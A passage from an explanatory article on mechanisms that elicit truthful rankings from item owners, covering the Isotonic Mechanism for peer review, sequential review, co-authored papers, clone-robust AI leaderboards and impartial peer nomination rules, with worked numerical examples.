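| 7, 3, 5 | 7, 4, 4: payoff 81 | 7, 3, 5: payoff 83 |
| 5, 7, 3 | 6, 6, 3: payoff 81 | 5, 7, 3: payoff 83 |
| 5, 3, 7 | 5, 5, 5: payoff 75 | 5, 3, 7: payoff 83 |
| 3, 7, 5 | 5, 5, 5: payoff 75 | 3, 7, 5: payoff 83 |
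| 3, 5, 7 | 5, 5, 5: payoff 75 | 3, 5, 7: payoff 83 |
| Average | 78.3 | 82.7 |

If the author answers "yes", the appraiser must use one particular order, whereas a "no" lets the appraiser choose among the other five and usually find one that fits the raw scores without pooling. The author therefore does better by saying "no", even though the true answer is "yes".

Su proves this for normal errors, both for the squared payoff and for a version in which negative scores count as zero. If the true scores were equal, all rankings would give the same average payoff by symmetry. "No" allows any ranking but one, so the adjusted scores can stay closer to the raw ones than under a single ranking, which makes the sum of their squares larger. "No" is strictly better in this case, so it remains better when the true scores differ by a small enough amount. When the true scores are far apart, the owner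 can still do better by answering honestly. With true scores of 9, 5 and 1 and no errors, the owner gets 107 for "yes" and 99 for "no".

Su leaves open which mergers of rankings are truthful in general, but he does identify two useful kinds.

### Questions for owners who know less

In a *coarse ranking*, the appraiser fixes the sizes of several groups, and the owner decides which items go in the top group, which in the next, and so on, without comparing items within a group. The appraiser might ask for her best paper, her top two out of six, or the top tenth of her items followed by the next tenth. She has 15 possible answers when naming her top two out of six, compared with 720 when ranking all six.

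To adjust the scores, the appraiser sorts the items within each group from highest to lowest raw score and then pools as usual. If three papers have raw scores of 6, 8 and 3 and the author has named paper 1 as her best, the order stays 6, 8, 3. Pooling then averages the 6 and the 8, which gives 7, 7, 3.

Su proves that the owner does best by reporting the true groups, under the same assumptions as for a full ranking. The earlier proof needs a change, because the order within a group now depends on the errors. He reassigns the errors so that each group contains the same ones under the honest answer as under the false one. The honest list's running totals are then again at least as high as the false list's at every place, and the rest of the earlier proof applies.

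This question suits an owner who can tell her strong items from her weak ones but can't rank the strong ones. Su's example is a manufacturer who makes known numbers of products in several grades and can't tell products of the same grade apart. But the appraiser has to get the group sizes roughly right, because an author who knows only that three of her papers are well ahead of the rest can't say for certain which are the top two.

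In a *local ranking*, the appraiser divides the items into subgroups, and the owner ranks the items within each one. This suits a team leader whose members have each told her how their own products compare, but where nobody has compared products made by different members. If two members made three products each, she has 6 × 6 = 36 possible answers. It is easy to prove that she will be honest, because her payoff is a sum over items and her ranking of one subgroup affects only the scores in that subgroup. The appraiser is in effect running a separate Isotonic Mechanism for each subgroup. He can also ask for a coarse ranking within each subgroup, and the owner will still be honest.

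Su and colleagues suggest dividing a prolific author's papers by topic in this way. They aim to even out the benefits between authors with many papers and those with few, but an author may also find it easier to compare two papers on the same topic.

### Letting the owner choose the question

An appraiser who doesn't know what an owner knows can offer her several questions, each of which she would answer truthfully if asked it alone, and let her answer whichever she likes. Su shows that the owner will still be honest, because for any false answer she could do at least as well by answering the same question truthfully.

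But she might not choose the question that would be most informative to the appraiser. If an owner's payoff is convex, a coarse answer gives her at least as high a payoff as any full ranking that agrees with it, whatever the errors are, because the appraiser fills in the missing comparisons to fit the raw scores. In the example above, naming paper 1 as the best gave 7, 7, 3. The full ranking 1, 2, 3 gives the same scores, while 1, 3, 2 gives 6, 5.5, 5.5.

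An owner would do best by making no comparisons, since her raw scores would then stay unchanged. The author in the last section with true scores of 4 and 2 gets 24.25 on average from the true ranking but would get 24.5 from the raw scores. An owner who is free to choose will be honest but has a reason to be as vague as the rules allow.

This matters for conferences because OpenReview, the website that handles submissions, already lets authors rank papers as tied. If the organisers treat tied papers as a group that the author has left unranked, she can gain by declaring all her papers equal. *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* raises this possibility and proposes a minimum number of groups based on how many papers the author has submitted. Su suggests, for example, at least √*n* groups for *n* papers, with no group larger than a tenth of the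 total. An author with 30 papers would then need at least ten groups, but one with fewer than ten papers couldn't comply, so short lists would need a different rule.

Su and colleagues point out that authors with many papers may find it easier to compare pairs than to rank them all. They leave open how a conference could choose the pairs as it goes along and still have authors answer truthfully.

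### Where other questions may be possible

The theorem assumes that the appraiser chooses the closest scores that fit the report, measured by squared distance or another Bregman divergence. If he penalises disagreement with the report instead of requiring the scores to fit it, the owner might answer a different set of questions truthfully. Su leaves that problem open.

He also requires honesty under every convex payoff. An appraiser who knows the owner's payoff can sometimes ask for more information. If the payoff is the sum of the squares of the final scores, and the errors in the raw scores are independent and identically distributed with mean zero, he can ask for the exact ratios between the true scores. He then chooses the list of scores with those ratios that is closest to the raw scores. For true scores of 4 and 2, the owner's expected payoff is 20 plus the variance of one error if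 she reports the true ratio of 2 to 1. Reporting 3 to 1 reduces the 20 to 19.6, and 1 to 1 reduces it to 18.

The appraiser learns more from the ratio than from a ranking, but he has to be right about the owner's payoff. If she only wants the highest total score, reporting the true ratio gives her 6 on average, while falsely reporting 3 to 2 gives her about 6.15.

Another limitation is that Su's proof uses the case in which the reviewers make no errors. He asks whether a different condition might apply when there is always some error. Yan, Su and Fan partly answer this for raw scores from an exponential family, considering only questions whose regions have flat boundaries. If such a question is truthful, they prove, each boundary must have the form

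*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ = constant.

Yan, Su and Fan do this by considering true scores so large that the errors become negligible, so Su's argument applies again. The result still rules out questions about absolute levels, but it does not rule out a question about a fixed gap, such as whether one paper is at least two points better than another. They expect that the constant must always be zero but prove this only for normally distributed scores.

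Their proof also requires that a paper's expected score can be any real number. This excludes the binomial distribution, although they consider it an ideal model for review scores, which have a minimum and a maximum. Authors whose papers have binomial scores will still report a coarse ranking truthfully under the same conditions as a full one, but nobody has shown that a ranking is the most detailed information an appraiser can get them to report truthfully.

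## Payoffs that level off, jump at a pass mark or differ between items

The results so far assume a convex payoff that is the same for every item. Many owners have other payoffs. An author may only want as many acceptances as possible, and a company may care more about the rating of its best-selling product than about its other ratings.

### Payoffs that level off

A concave payoff reverses the last step of Su's proof, so no ranking gives the owner a lower expected payoff than the true one.

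In the earlier two-paper example, the true scores were 4 and 2, and the reviewers overrated one paper by 1.5 and underrated the other by 1.5. The results below assume that the author's payoff is the sum of the square roots of her scores.

| Raw scores | Adjusted scores and payoff, true ranking | Adjusted scores and payoff, reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 3.5 | 3, 3: payoff 3.46 | 2.5, 3.5: payoff 3.45 |
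| 5.5, 0.5 | 5.5, 0.5: payoff 3.05 | 3, 3: payoff 3.46 |
| Average | 3.26 | 3.46 |

This author gains when the appraiser pools her scores, so she wants the reviewers to prefer the paper she ranked lower.

With more items, her best report under a concave payoff is the exact reverse of the truth. Moving a better item up the list never lowers the expected payoff when the payoff is convex, so moving it down never lowers the expected payoff when the payoff is concave. A simulation in *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* tests the convex case with four papers whose true scores are 8, 7, 6 and 4, using three reviews per paper and a squared payoff. Of the 24 possible rankings, the true one gave the highest payoff, and the next three best rankings each differed from it by one swap of neighbouring papers.

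If an appraiser knew that all the owners had concave payoffs, he could recover the true order by reversing each list. But he couldn't use that order to adjust the scores, because owners who expected him to reverse their lists would submit the opposite order.

### A pass mark

A payoff that jumps at a pass mark is neither convex nor concave. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (Zhang, Schoenebeck and Su, 2023) gives an example in which an author has three papers, *a*, *b* and *c*, with true scores of 2, −1 and −1. The conference accepts any paper with an adjusted score of at least 0, and the author wants as many acceptances as possible. The reviewers make no errors.

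| Reported order | Adjusted scores in that order | Papers accepted | Total quality of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* (true) | 2, −1, −1 | 1 | 2 |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 2 | 1 |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 |

When the author ranks her best paper last, the appraiser pools all three scores, which raises the two weak papers to the pass mark. Zhang and colleagues measure the conference's benefit by the total quality of the papers it accepts, which this lie reduces from 2 to 0. The conference would have done better using the raw scores alone.

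The result in the last row depends on the pooled score being exactly 0. If the reviewers make small errors that are as likely to be positive as negative, the pooled score falls below the pass mark about half the time, and then the author loses all three papers. The order in that row therefore gets her about 1.5 acceptances on average, while ranking *a* second almost certainly gets her two. Reviewer error changes which lie is best, but truthful ranking is still not her best choice.

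Whether lying helps the author depends on how far the better items are above the pass mark. Suppose reviewers make no errors and an author has two papers, one *s* points above the mark and the other *d* points below it. If the author reverses their order, both get the average score, so both pass if *s* is at least as large as *d* and both fail if it is smaller. An author whose better paper only just passes does better by being honest. An author with one outstanding paper and several that narrowly miss has the most to gain from lying.

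### Items that matter differently to the owner

Convexity isn't enough if the owner values some items more than others. Suppose her items have true scores of 3 and 1, the reviewers make no errors, and her payoff is

*x*₁ + 3*x*₂,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the adjusted scores. The payoff from each item is a straight line, which counts as convex. The true ranking leaves the scores at 3 and 1 and gives her 3 + 3 = 6. The reversed ranking changes both to 2 and gives her 2 + 6 = 8. Pooling takes a point from the item where it is worth 1 to her and adds it to the item where it is worth 3.

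If the weights were the other way round, so that her payoff was 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, the true ranking would give her 10 and the reversed one 8. Unequal weights are therefore harmless when the better item has the larger one. Su turns this into a general condition. He lets the payoff from an item depend on its true score *R* as well as its adjusted score *x*, and writes it as *U*(*x*; *R*). The owner will still rank honestly if *U* is convex in *x* and each further point of adjusted score is worth at least as much on an item with a higher true score:

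d*U*(*x*; *R*)/d*x* ≥ d*U*(*x*; *R*′)/d*x* whenever *R* > *R*′.

A payoff of the form *g*(*R*) × *h*(*x*) meets this condition if *g* is never negative, *h* is convex, and neither function ever decreases.

Su's proof compares the owner's payoff with the most she could get by reassigning the same adjusted scores among her items, with the highest score going to her best item, the next highest to her second-best, and so on. For example, suppose the better item has a weight of 3 and an adjusted score of 2.5, and the weaker one has a weight of 1 and an adjusted score of 3.5. She gets 11, but swapping the scores would give her 13. An honest ranking puts the adjusted scores in the best order for her, so she gets the maximum. Su shows that this maximum never falls when the scores become more unequal in the sense of majorization, and from there the original proof applies. A false ranking can make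 the scores more even, put them on the wrong items, or both.

The condition is plausible for an author who wants attention for her best work. It is less plausible for one whose best paper will find readers anyway, while her weakest needs a good score to be noticed. The appraiser can't check which kind of author he has, because he would need to know both the true scores and her preferences. If he knows which items matter equally to her, he can ask for a local ranking within each of those groups, which she will give honestly if her payoff is convex.

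### Measured acceptance and award curves

Wen and colleagues used past conference decisions to test whether authors' payoffs are convex. They couldn't observe what an author gets from a score, so they used the probability that a paper with that score is selected instead. Their data came from the machine-learning conferences ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations) from 2019 to 2023 and NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023. They estimated the probability of selection from each paper's average review score using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no outcomes. They also grouped papers with similar scores and plotted the share selected in each group.

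At ICLR in 2021 and 2022, the probability of acceptance was close to zero for low scores, rose steeply between about 4.5 and 6.5, and levelled off near 1 for scores above 7. The curve for oral presentations in 2022 had a similar shape, but rose steeply between about 7 and 9.

An author who wants acceptances therefore has a payoff that is convex on the lower part of the curve and concave on the upper part. We illustrate this with a logistic curve that gives a paper a 12% chance of acceptance at a score of 4.5, 50% at 5.5 and 88% at 6.5. The table assumes no reviewer errors.

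| Scores of the two papers | Expected acceptances, true ranking | Expected acceptances, reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 7 and 6 | 1.68 | 1.76 |
| 7 and 4.5 | 1.07 | 1.24 |

An author with two weak papers does best by ranking them honestly, but the other two authors gain by lying. The conference can't tell from a ranking which kind of author sent it.

Awards are so rare that Wen and colleagues had to combine several years of data. They converted the ICLR scores to a common scale of 0 to 9 and counted all paper awards, including those for runners-up, as "best paper" awards. At both conferences, the fitted probability of an award rose faster and faster with the review score, up to the top of the scale. Their explanation is that review scores have a maximum but paper quality does not, so the award curve would also level off, but only at scores higher than reviewers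 can give.

Using logistic regression weakens this test. A logistic curve is convex wherever its fitted probability is below one half, so the second derivative that Wen and colleagues calculate from it is bound to be positive if fewer than half of the top-scoring papers win awards. The shares in the separate groups of papers are better evidence because they don't depend on the fitted formula, but each rests on only a few awards. A more convincing test would fit a curve that could bend either way.

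The data also come from conferences that didn't adjust scores. The theorem is about the payoff from an adjusted score, and award committees might treat adjusted scores differently from raw ones.

### Is a selection probability what authors value?

Selection probabilities have the advantage that anyone can check them against public records, while an author's preferences are private. The probabilities for an author's papers add up to her expected number of awards. Wen and colleagues describe her goal as winning at least one award, and the chance of that is almost equal to the expected number when awards are rare. For example, if she has two papers that each have an independent 5% chance, the expected number is 0.1 and the chance of at least one award is 0.0975.

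But the sum treats all selections as equally valuable, although a first acceptance may matter far more to a student than a fifth does to her supervisor. It also leaves out any value the score itself has. Yan, Su and Fan point out that ICLR publishes its reviews, so a high score can improve a paper's reputation even after the conference has accepted it. The payoff would then keep rising where the acceptance curve is flat, though not necessarily at an increasing rate.

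Authors care about both acceptances and awards. On the illustrative acceptance curve above, going from 6 to 7 adds 0.22 to the probability of acceptance, while going from 7 to 8 adds only 0.04. Suppose the same two steps add 0.001 and 0.01 to the probability of an award. For the second step to be worth as much as the first, an award would have to be worth about 20 acceptances. Some authors may value awards that highly, but the convex award curve alone doesn't show that they do.

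Wen and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only accepted papers, so their argument applies to a ranking that the conference uses only for awards. If the same ranking also affects acceptance, the author has to weigh both effects when she submits it, and the part of her payoff that levels off may determine what she reports.

### Reviewing papers in the reported order

Zhang and colleagues propose a different use of the ranking, called sequential review, for authors who want acceptances. In the simplest version, the conference starts by reviewing the paper that the author ranked first. If it accepts that paper, it reviews the next one, and so on. Once it rejects a paper, it rejects all the author's lower-ranked papers without review.

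The conference judges each paper it reviews on that paper's own raw score, so a strong paper can't lift a weak one over the pass mark. In the example with true scores of 2, −1 and −1, the honest author gets one acceptance before the process stops. If she ranks a weak paper first, the conference rejects it and never reviews the strong one.

The author's payoff here is the sum of her rewards from accepted papers. A reward may depend on a paper's true quality, as long as a better paper never brings a smaller reward. This assumption covers an author who cares only about the number of acceptances, and doesn't require convexity.

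It does not cover all unequal weights, however. Say her better paper has a chance *p*₁ of acceptance if reviewed and is worth *v*₁ to her when accepted, and *p*₂ and *v*₂ are the same figures for the weaker paper. The true order gives her *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₁*p*₂*v*₂ on average and the reversed order *p*₂*v*₂ + *p*₁*p*₂*v*₁, so honesty is at least as good when

*v*₁ × *p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) ≥ *v*₂ × *p*₂/(1 − *p*₂).

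If the chances are 0.8 and 0.6 and both papers are worth 1, honesty gives her 1.28 and the lie 1.08. If the weaker paper is worth 3, honesty gives 2.24 and the lie 2.28. Under sequential review, honesty is therefore still her better option if she values the weaker paper somewhat more than the stronger one, but not if she values it much more.

### When sequential review keeps authors honest

Stopping at the first rejection is harsh, so Zhang and colleagues allow more lenient rules. In general, the author has a *standing* that changes after each review and determines the chance that the conference will review her next paper. They prove that the true ranking is her best report if the reviewers' errors are independent draws from the same distribution and the rules meet these conditions:

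- A higher score never lowers a paper's chance of acceptance.
- Better standing never lowers the chance that the conference reviews the next paper.
- A higher score never worsens her standing, and neither does having had better standing before the review.
- If two consecutive papers get different scores, her standing afterwards is at least as good if the higher score came first.

A further, technical condition covers cases in which large errors make the weaker of two papers score higher. An honest report may then do worse than a false one in a single draw of the errors, so the proof combines two draws in which the errors of neighbouring papers are swapped. Each paper that the conference accepts under the false order then has a counterpart, at least as good, that it accepts under the corrected order. These conditions are sufficient for honesty but not necessary.

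Under one rule that meets these conditions, the conference always continues reviewing an author's papers after an acceptance, and continues after a rejection with a probability that never falls as the rejected paper's score rises. Another rule gives each author a pool of credit. Each review adds or subtracts credit depending on the score, and the conference stops reviewing when the pool is negative. Zhang and colleagues prove that authors are honest if the credit is an increasing, convex function of the score. This rule also requires convexity, but in the conference's own formula rather than in the author's private preferences.

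Small changes to these rules can let authors gain by lying. If the conference limits the size of the pool, an author with two outstanding papers does better by ranking one or two borderline papers between them, because the second outstanding paper adds nothing to a pool that is already full.

Reviewing papers in pairs causes a similar problem. Suppose the conference reviews two papers at a time and continues only if it accepts at least one of them. An author has two outstanding papers that are certain to be accepted and four borderline ones that each have an even chance. If she ranks them honestly, she can expect 3.75 acceptances, because the second pair has a one-in-four chance of both being rejected, which would leave the third pair unreviewed. If she moves one outstanding paper to third place, the conference will review all six and she can expect 4. A second acceptance in a pair does nothing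 to get the next pair reviewed, so she spreads her successes out, as she does under the previous rule.

### What sequential review costs

The simplest rule rejects many good papers because a paper ranked above them had bad luck in review. If an author has five equally good papers, each with a 70% chance of acceptance when reviewed, the one she ranks last has only a 17% chance, because the four above it must be accepted first. The more lenient rules reduce this effect but don't remove it. An author can never get more papers accepted than she would if the conference reviewed them all with the same pass mark, so she would have no reason to submit a ranking if it were optional.

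The conference benefits because the papers it doesn't review are mostly weak. Zhang and colleagues simulated a lenient version using paper scores and the number of papers per author at ICLR from 2021 to 2023. It needed over 20% fewer reviews than ordinary reviewing while accepting papers of at least the same total quality. In the simulation, authors know the exact quality of their papers, so the saving would probably be smaller in practice.

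Sequential review also discourages authors from padding their submissions. An extra paper at the bottom of the list is less likely to be reviewed and, unlike under the Isotonic Mechanism, can't help the papers above it. Zhang and colleagues show that sequential review raises the value of an additional good paper relative to an additional weak one, compared with ordinary reviewing.

The largest practical drawback is delay. If one author has submitted 20 papers, the conference may need 20 rounds of review, one after another. It could instead review all the papers at once and then apply the stopping rule to the completed reviews. The incentives would be the same, but the conference would save no work and would have to reject some papers despite good reviews.

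Zhang and colleagues suggest a compromise with two rounds. In the first round, the conference gets two reviews for each author's top three papers, or for the top half of her list if that is more, and one review for each of the rest. It then rejects every paper with two negative reviews, along with everything its author ranked below it. In the second round, each remaining paper gets more reviews, for a total of four, and the conference makes its final decisions in the order of each author's ranking.

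## Items with several owners, and rivals ranked against each other

So far, each owner has been the only person ranking her items. But most conference papers have several authors, who may rank the same papers differently, and many owners compete for the same prize or position. In both cases, an owner has to consider what other people will report.

### Papers with several authors

*An Isotonic Mechanism for Overlapping Ownership* (Guo, Su and colleagues, 2023) extends the Isotonic Mechanism to shared papers. It starts with the case where every author wrote every paper. Each author ranks the papers, and the appraiser computes adjusted scores from each ranking, then averages them, possibly giving some authors more weight than others. For example, suppose the raw scores are 6, 8 and 3. If one author ranks the papers 1, 2, 3 (best first), the adjusted scores are 7, 7 and 3. If a co-author ranks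 them 2, 1, 3, the scores stay at 6, 8 and 3. With equal weights, the final scores are 6.5, 7.5 and 3.

Guo and colleagues prove that honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if the assumptions of the single-owner theorem hold for every author. An author then can't gain by misreporting if her co-authors are honest.

The proof uses convexity twice. If a payoff is convex, the payoff from an average of several scores is at most the average of the payoffs from each. An author's payoff from the final scores is therefore at most the weighted average of the payoffs each ranking would have given her on its own. By the single-owner theorem, none of those rankings would have given her a higher expected payoff than the true one. When everyone is honest, all the rankings are the same and her expected payoff reaches that maximum.

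The honest equilibrium is also *payoff dominant*, meaning that no other equilibrium gives any author more. But other equilibria may exist. Guo and colleagues describe a game in which two authors get 10 and 11 if both tell the truth, 3 and 4 if both report the same false ranking, and 1 each if their reports differ. An author who expects her co-author to report the false ranking does best to report it too, although both would do better if both told the truth. In experiments with such games, people often choose the outcome that is best for everyone, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

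Honesty is not a dominant strategy, however. Guo and colleagues show with a small example that an author's best report can depend on her co-author's. In a simplified version without reviewer errors, three papers have true scores of 7, 4 and 3, two authors have equal weight, and the first author's payoff is the sum of the squared scores. Her co-author wrongly reports the order 3, 1, 2.

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Her payoff |
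|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from the co-author's ranking | 5 | 4 | 5 | |
| Final scores if she reports 1, 2, 3 (true) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 68 |
| Final scores if she reports 1, 3, 2 | 6 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 68.125 |

The co-author's mistake has brought paper 3 level with paper 2. Her own false report then moves a quarter of a point from one to the other, which makes the scores more unequal and raises her payoff. This can happen even if the co-author is honest, since he may just have a different opinion of the papers. The equilibrium result therefore depends on co-authors both being honest and agreeing about the order.

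### Dividing shared papers into blocks

Co-authors usually share only some of their papers. If the appraiser averages each paper's scores over its authors, an author can gain by lying. Suppose three papers have true scores of 9, 8 and 4 and the reviewers make no errors. Two authors wrote papers 1 and 2 together, and a third wrote papers 2 and 3. Each author's payoff is the number of points above 5 on her own papers.

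If everyone is honest, the third author gets 3 from paper 2 and nothing from paper 3. If she reverses her two papers, her ranking gives both a 6. Paper 3 rises to 6 because she is its only author, but paper 2 falls only to 7.33 because the other two authors' rankings still give it an 8. Her payoff rises from 3 to 3.33. The lie helps her because she has all the influence over her weak paper's score but only a third of the influence over her strong paper's.

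The appraiser can prevent this only if each author has the same share of the total weight on every paper that he compares using her ranking, though shares can differ between authors. Guo and colleagues meet this condition by dividing the papers into *blocks* and using an author's ranking within a block only if she wrote every paper in it. They then average the adjusted scores separately for each block. In the example, papers 1 and 2 could form a block ranked by their two shared authors, while paper 3 would keep its raw score. Honesty is an equilibrium for any such division. The conference may still ask authors to rank all their papers, but it must commit to ignoring comparisons between blocks.

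This can waste much information. If three people have each written one paper with each of the others, any division lets the appraiser use at most one person's ranking. Guo and colleagues considered a more flexible design that gives each author her own division of her papers and her own weights. They proved that any such mechanism that is always truthful obtains no truthful comparison that a single shared division could not. Their result covers only mechanisms that average isotonic scores in this way, so a different kind of mechanism might do better.

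A large block gives the appraiser more comparisons, but usually fewer people have written all the papers in it. More authors per block help only when they make mistakes, because authors who know the true order all send the same ranking. Finding the best division into blocks is computationally hard, so Guo and colleagues propose a fast approximation. It picks the author with the most unassigned papers, makes those papers a block, and repeats. It always achieves at least half of the best possible value on two measures of how much ranking information the blocks contain, one of which is the sum of the squared block sizes.

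On ICLR authorship records from 2021 to 2023, the method used rankings from only 36–40% of the authors with two or more papers. Choosing authors at random raised this to 56–61% but reduced the sum of squared block sizes by about 36%. A conference therefore has to give up some comparisons to consult more of its authors.

### Near-copies on AI leaderboards

The developers of AI models compete on public leaderboards. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site estimates a score for each model using the Bradley–Terry model, in which model A, with score *R*_A, beats model B with probability

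e^(*R*_A) / (e^(*R*_A) + e^(*R*_B)).

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how a developer can improve its ranking by submitting near-copies, or *clones*, of the same model. At the time, the top-ranked model beat the 20th in only 58% of votes, so chance errors in the scores could easily change the order.

Each clone gets its own votes and so has its own chance of a lucky score. Suppose ten developers have equally good models. Each has a 10% chance of coming first, but a developer that submits five copies has five of the 14 entries and a 36% chance. With *n* developers, one that submits *k* copies has a *k*/(*k* + *n* − 1) chance. Clones also affect the other models' scores by giving them another opponent, which can help or hurt the developer. Hays and colleagues prove that the extra chance outweighs this effect when there are enough models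 and votes, provided that the cloned model has a real but uncertain chance of winning a leaderboard that matters to its developer.

Under their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, each developer ranks its own models. A model's corrected score is the lowest estimated score among that model and those its developer ranked above it. If a developer ranks copy 1, with an estimated score of 1.2, above copy 2, with an estimated score of 1.5, both get 1.2, whereas the Isotonic Mechanism would give both 1.35.

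Taking the lowest score instead of the average removes the benefit of cloning. Suppose a developer submits two copies and ranks copy 1 first. Each copy's score is independently one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. The table shows the error in the developer's best score.

| Errors of copies 1 and 2 | No correction | Averaging | You-Rank-We-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
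| +1, −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1, +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

A single copy would also have an average error of 0. Averaging halves the benefit of the clone but doesn't remove it, for the same reason that an author can gain from an extra paper at the bottom of her ranking. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, the copy the developer ranked first always gets the best score, so the developer has to pick that copy before the voting.

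The mechanism is only *approximately clone-robust* because a clone still affects the scores of other models. Hays and colleagues define a developer's payoff as the value it places on the leaderboards it wins, divided by the value it places on all leaderboards. They prove that for any small amount, such as 0.01, enough models and enough votes per pair ensure that a developer who clones or omits models gains at most that much over submitting each distinct model once. This holds for any fixed set of rankings, true or false. The result doesn't show that existing leaderboards have enough votes.

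### Developers who misrank their models

Developers may have reasons to misrank their own models. Suppose a company has a closed model that is slightly better than its open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The closed model has no chance of leading the overall table, but the open one could win the open-weight leaderboard. If the company ranks them truthfully, an unlucky score for the closed model also pulls down the open model's score, so the company does better to rank the open model first.

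Hays and colleagues solve this by correcting scores separately within each leaderboard. The closed model can't affect the open-weight leaderboard, and a developer that submits one copy of each model does best by ranking them truthfully, regardless of the number of votes. But two models may appear in different orders on different leaderboards, which could confuse users.

A developer may also not know which of its models users will prefer. Another version of the mechanism uses the developer's ranking only for models whose scores are too close to separate statistically. With enough votes, the final order is therefore correct whatever developers report.

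Hays and colleagues tested the original mechanism by simulating new votes on the models listed on Arena on 1 January 2026, treating their listed scores as correct. Under the existing method, a single clone raised some models by seven or more places. The largest gains were in categories such as coding, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, the average gain was close to zero, although a few models still rose by about two places.

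The mechanism also made the overall ranking more accurate when developers ranked correctly. Hays and colleagues measured accuracy by the number of swaps of neighbouring models needed to turn a ranking into the true one, and You-Rank-We-Rank's rankings often needed dozens fewer swaps than the existing method's. They then added random errors to the developers' rankings, up to about 400 swaps in a list of about 300 models. The mechanism remained more accurate at most levels of error and did worse only when the number of swaps was comparable to the number of models. Because the errors were random, the test shows little about developers who misrank on purpose. The simulation also assumes that votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

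On a real leaderboard, models arrive over time, so a developer could submit a clone, see its score, and then add another clone at the top of the developer's own ranking. It could repeat this until a clone scores well by chance. Hays and colleagues leave this problem open.

### Rivals who nominate each other

In the previous cases, participants ranked only their own items, but some groups ask competitors to judge each other, for instance when colleagues choose one of themselves for an award. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) surveys methods for preventing manipulation in such contests. Suppose *a* nominates *b* and *c*, *b* nominates *c*, and *c* thinks that *a* and *b* both deserve the prize. If *c* nominates both, he ties with *b* on two nominations, but he wins outright if he leaves out *b*.

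A rule is *impartial* if nobody's report can affect their own chance of winning. A participant who cares only about winning then has no reason to misreport, but no reason to report truthfully either. An impartial rule therefore relies on participants having honest opinions and being willing to give them.

*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) describes a simple impartial rule. The organiser divides the participants into two groups and selects from each group the members with the most nominations from the other group. Suppose six applicants are competing for two grants, one for each group, with A, B and C in the first group and D, E and F in the second.

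| Applicant | Nominates | All nominations received | Nominations from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, E | 2 | 2 |
| B | E | 3 | 1 |
| C | B, D | 0 | 0 |
| D | A | 1 | 1 |
| E | A | 3 | 2 |
| F | B, E | 0 | 0 |

The partition rule selects A and E, with five nominations between them, while a simple count would select B and E, with six. Under a simple count, A could tie with both by withdrawing its own nominations. Withdrawing them wouldn't change A's chances under the partition rule, because A's nominations affect only who wins the second group.

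A fixed division works badly if all the nominations are within groups, because the organiser then ignores them all. Alon and colleagues therefore divide the participants at random. With two groups, the winners get on average at least a quarter of the highest possible number of nominations. To see why, suppose there is one prize and only one nomination, from A to B. B is sure to benefit from it only if the two are in different groups and the organiser picks the winner from B's group, and each of these has a one-in-two chance. When there are many prizes, using more groups brings the guaranteed share close to 100%.

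### The limits of impartial rules

That guarantee requires randomness. Alon and colleagues prove that if a rule without randomness must select a fixed number of people, but not everyone, it can't be impartial and also guarantee any positive share of the possible nominations, even if it selects all but one person.

The proof is short for three people and two prizes. Suppose the rule leaves out person 3 when nobody nominates anyone. Consider only nominations of person 3, which can come from person 1, person 2, both or neither. In the first three cases, the rule must select person 3, because nobody else has a nomination. Across the four cases there are eight prizes. Person 3 gets three, so the other two people get five between them. But person 1's nomination can't affect whether he wins, so he wins in an even number of the four cases, and so does person 2. Their combined total must therefore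 be even, which contradicts the count of five.

With one prize, even a random rule can't guarantee more than half of the highest number of nominations. If two people nominate each other, at least one of them wins with probability at most one half. If that person withdraws her nomination, her chance of winning stays the same, even though she is now the only person nominated. In *Optimal Impartial Selection*, Fischer and Klimm found a random rule that achieves this half, as Alon and colleagues had conjectured.

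*Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (Holzman and Moulin, 2013) studies groups in which everyone must nominate exactly one other person for a single prize. The first of two further limits it proves is that if an impartial rule without randomness uses only the number of nominations each person gets, and not who made them, the same person must always win. This is because a person's ballot can't affect her own result, and if all ballots count alike, no ballot can affect anyone's result.

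They also show that no impartial rule can ensure both that a person nominated by all the others wins and that a person nominated by nobody loses. Drawing one nomination at random comes close. A person without nominations can't win, but someone nominated by all nine of her colleagues wins only 90% of the time, because the organiser may draw her own nomination, which is for someone else.

Holzman and Moulin propose dividing people into districts. A person becomes a local winner if a majority of her district nominates her, and the local winners then compete for nominations from everyone who is not a local winner. If no district has a local winner, the prize goes to a default person chosen in advance, who may have no nominations. Holzman and Moulin expect this to be rare when there are many districts and people tend to nominate members of their own district.

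An organiser who can award more than one prize has more ways to encourage truthful nominations. Tamura and Ohseto (2014), in *Impartial nomination correspondences*, give the prize to the person with the most nominations. A runner-up also wins if she is one nomination behind a single leader whom she herself nominated. She could have tied for first place by nominating someone else, so the extra prize removes her reason to do so.

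### Collusion between rankers

Impartiality keeps people from helping themselves by lying, but two people can still lie to help each other. In the grant example, B and D both lose. Suppose they agree that B will nominate D instead of E, and D will nominate B instead of A. B then has two nominations from the other group to A's one, and D has two to E's one, so B and D both win. Drawing the groups at random makes such a deal less reliable, because their nominations of each other count only if they are in different groups, but they can still gain from it.

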